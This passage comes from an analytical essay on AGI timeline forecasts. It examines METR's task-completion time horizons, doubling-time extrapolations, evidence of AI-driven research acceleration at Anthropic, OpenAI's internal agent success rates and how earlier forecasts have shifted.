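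The framing of a question can change the forecasts even when the definition stays the same. A survey can ask for the year by which something is 50% likely, or for the probability that it happens by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing effects move the estimates by 10 to 15 years. A difference of that size between two surveys may therefore come entirely from how they framed the question.

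The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is easy to misread because it comes with a condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The 2050 date applies only if that happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and the date by which the overall chance reaches 50% is later than 2050. Lifland and colleagues attach a condition too. Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, although Anthropic's own chief executive has called for a slower pace. If companies did slow down, a late arrival would not prove the forecast wrong.

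A median also doesn't show how a forecast's probability is spread over time. Patel expects AGI either this decade or much later. The computing power used to train the leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, and he argued in 2025 that limits on chips, electricity and money would prevent growth at this rate from continuing beyond 2030. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, and the chance of AGI in any given year would fall. Someone with this view can give the same median as someone who expects steady progress, but plan very differently for 2029.

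### What METR's time horizon measures

Several of the earliest dates rest on measurements by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert.
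2. The AI agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a 12-hour horizon and b = 1. It completes half of all 12-hour tasks, 80% of 3-hour tasks and 90% of tasks that take an hour and twenty minutes.

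The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the model works. A model might finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes, or take longer than a person would.

METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. A full working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings between the two is

log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8

How long 3.8 doublings take depends on which trend continues. METR (2026) measured a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

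*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have reached a time horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. The horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 40 hours at Astra's launch in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. This is only a rough check because METR changed its set of tasks in between, but the trend of early 2026 seems to have held. A working month is about 2.1 doublings beyond 40 hours.

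| Doubling time | One month at 50%, from Opus 4.6 | One month at 50%, from Astra | One month at 90%, from Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | October 2027 | June 2029 |

The last column allows for reliability, because an employer would not keep someone who failed at half their projects. With b = 1, a model that completes 90% of month-long tasks must have a 50% horizon nine times as long, or about 1,500 hours, which takes another 3.2 doublings. If success falls off more gradually than that as tasks get longer, reaching 90% takes even longer.

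The table doesn't account for knowledge built up on the job. METR times human contractors on self-contained tasks, so a month-long task is one that a skilled newcomer could finish in a month. An employee in her seventh month also uses what she learned in the first six. A model with a horizon of a month or even a year could still need the same correction about slow openings every Monday, as Patel complains. But to complete a month of unfamiliar work, an agent must at least keep track of what it learns during that month.

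The AI Futures Project also forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder, and turning a horizon into a date for it takes a lot of judgement. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo at first thought this required models to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time. After seeing Opus 4.6, he reduced the requirement to one year. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

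### How good the measurements are

METR has warned repeatedly that it was running out of long enough tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The January version of the task set had 31 longer tasks, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In May, METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

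In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A 40-hour horizon for Astra is therefore less certain than a one-hour horizon for an older model.

An independent check suggests that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and including the failed ones raised the horizons by 28 to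 47%.

An error by a factor of 2.3 amounts to only 1.2 doublings, or about four and a half months at 3.6 months each. An error in the doubling time matters more because it repeats with every doubling. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which could cause such an error. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and real growth would be faster than METR reports.

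### Evidence that progress is speeding up

All the dates in the extrapolation assume a constant doubling time. The main evidence that progress will go faster comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led many people to change their forecasts. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for 11 weeks, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, on tasks with clear goals.

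The central figure comes from an index that combines many test scores. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that the data include three internal models better than anything the public has seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.)

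METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the old pace is 1, the share due to AI gives

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues derive the same figure and calculate that it puts the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The figure is sensitive to assumptions about how difficult the tests are. When METR varied those assumptions, the speed-up since October 2025 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would range from 1.1 to 2.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR raised itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Anthropic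 also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

Even so, METR had better access than any other outside group, and its overall estimate already allows for a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. That range can be applied to the disagreement between Patel and Kokotajlo. In October 2026, about 5 years and 8 months of Patel's seven years remained. If the new pace applies to this problem and stays constant, learning on the job would arrive as follows:

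| Pace compared with 2025 | Even odds by |
|---|---|
| 1 | June 2032 |
| 1.3 | February 2031 |
| 2 | August 2029 |
| 3 | September 2028 |

METR's best guess therefore falls between those of the two men, and only the top of its range reaches Kokotajlo's date without further acceleration. But he does expect further acceleration, and a pace of 2.5 from October 2026 would be enough to get there by the end of 2028. Patel could answer that higher test scores on well-defined tasks don't show faster progress towards a new way of learning, for which nobody has a good test.

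Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of their AI researcher in several ways:

- Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out gives late 2027.
- Extending what employees report about how much faster AI makes their work gives mid-2028.
- Running their full model many times, and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, gives February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May.

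These methods draw on overlapping evidence, much of it from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Self-reports can also be badly wrong. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model made them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

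Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve itself, separates two conclusions that people drew from the report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The loop he describes is

better AI → more research labour → more total research effort → better AI

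Recent improvements in AI produced much more research labour than he had expected. It is less clear how much that labour can achieve without more computing power for experiments. A speed-up of about a factor of two without reaching this limit contradicts economists who thought the limit would apply almost immediately, but it could still apply later. Kokotajlo's forecast for learning on the job depends on the feedback loop continuing past that point.

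Zvi agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Evidence that real work will take longer

OpenAI has measured its agents on research tasks from its own work, and the results are much less impressive than a 40-hour horizon suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for tasks that agents completed without help:

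| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Putting these figures into METR's curve, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths of the two groups, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. But Astra's 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times as long as the October figure.

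On the same curve, the horizon at 80% success rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Agents got much better at completing long tasks some of the time, but hardly better at completing shorter ones dependably. This estimate is crude, because there are only two points for each month and 80% is far outside the range of the data. But it agrees with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which the writer Ramez Naam finds that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's method are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap is growing.

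Naam's explanation is that real work is messier than a benchmark. METR needs tasks with a clear start and a checkable result, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train a model on.

Differences between the human workers may also explain part of the gap between the two horizons. METR times contractors, who have to familiarize themselves with each task. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the company's code and past experiments, a three-hour task for them might take a contractor several days. The gap would then partly reflect knowledge that the researchers gained on the job. OpenAI could test this by asking outside engineers to attempt a sample of the same tasks.

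Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

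METR found a similar weakness in its November tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which experiments to run takes the same kind of judgement, so these results are stronger evidence against a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 than against faster research with people in charge.

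This evidence makes the earliest dates for dependable, independent work look too early, but it doesn't support a return to mid-century forecasts. OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Developers also have an obvious way to improve an agent that fails two thirds of the time, which they wouldn't have for an ability that nobody can measure.

### The record of earlier forecasts

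Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2050, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The next best evidence is how much forecasters change their minds and how accurate they were on questions with earlier deadlines.

Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence became 13 years earlier, moving to 2047. The median for full automation of labour became 48 years earlier, moving to 2116. One year of news can't justify a 48-year change unless the earlier answers rested on little evidence. Forecasts on Metaculus also shifted much earlier.

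The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2027 when he wrote *AI 2027*, and 2028 by June 2025. At the start of 2026, he didn't expect the Automated Coder, an earlier step, until late 2029. In April he brought that forward to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and in November he thought one was likely in 2027. Changes in both directions suggest that he is responding to evidence rather than defending a date, and that the November forecast could change as much within a year.

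The largest recent change came from a surprise. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a chance of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. Lifland and colleagues mostly took this as a reason to revise the model. It is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose the chance really was 4% beforehand, and that METR would report such a speed-up 90% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not. The chance that it is real is then

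(0.04 × 0.9) ÷ (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 27%

If METR would make that mistake only 2% of the time, the answer rises to 65%. The answer depends heavily on the true error rate, which is hard for outsiders to judge while most of the evidence is secret. But the 4% came from a model with known weaknesses, so it deserves less weight than it has in the formula.

In 2025 Douglas and Bricken told Patel that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, a date that is now close. As Patel understood them, a user could tell such an agent to "go do my taxes", and it would find the receipts, write to people for missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the return. Patel bet against it. Astra's scores on computer use and whole workflows fall well short of that standard, so Patel was right about 2026 on the published evidence. His own even bet on 2028 is still open.

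Extending METR's trend from early 2026 would have predicted Astra's horizon quite well. This fits Patel's remark in December 2025 that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict and more useful at the rate sceptics predict. If that continues, forecasts that depend on test scores will come true before those that depend on how well an AI editor does its job in its seventh month.
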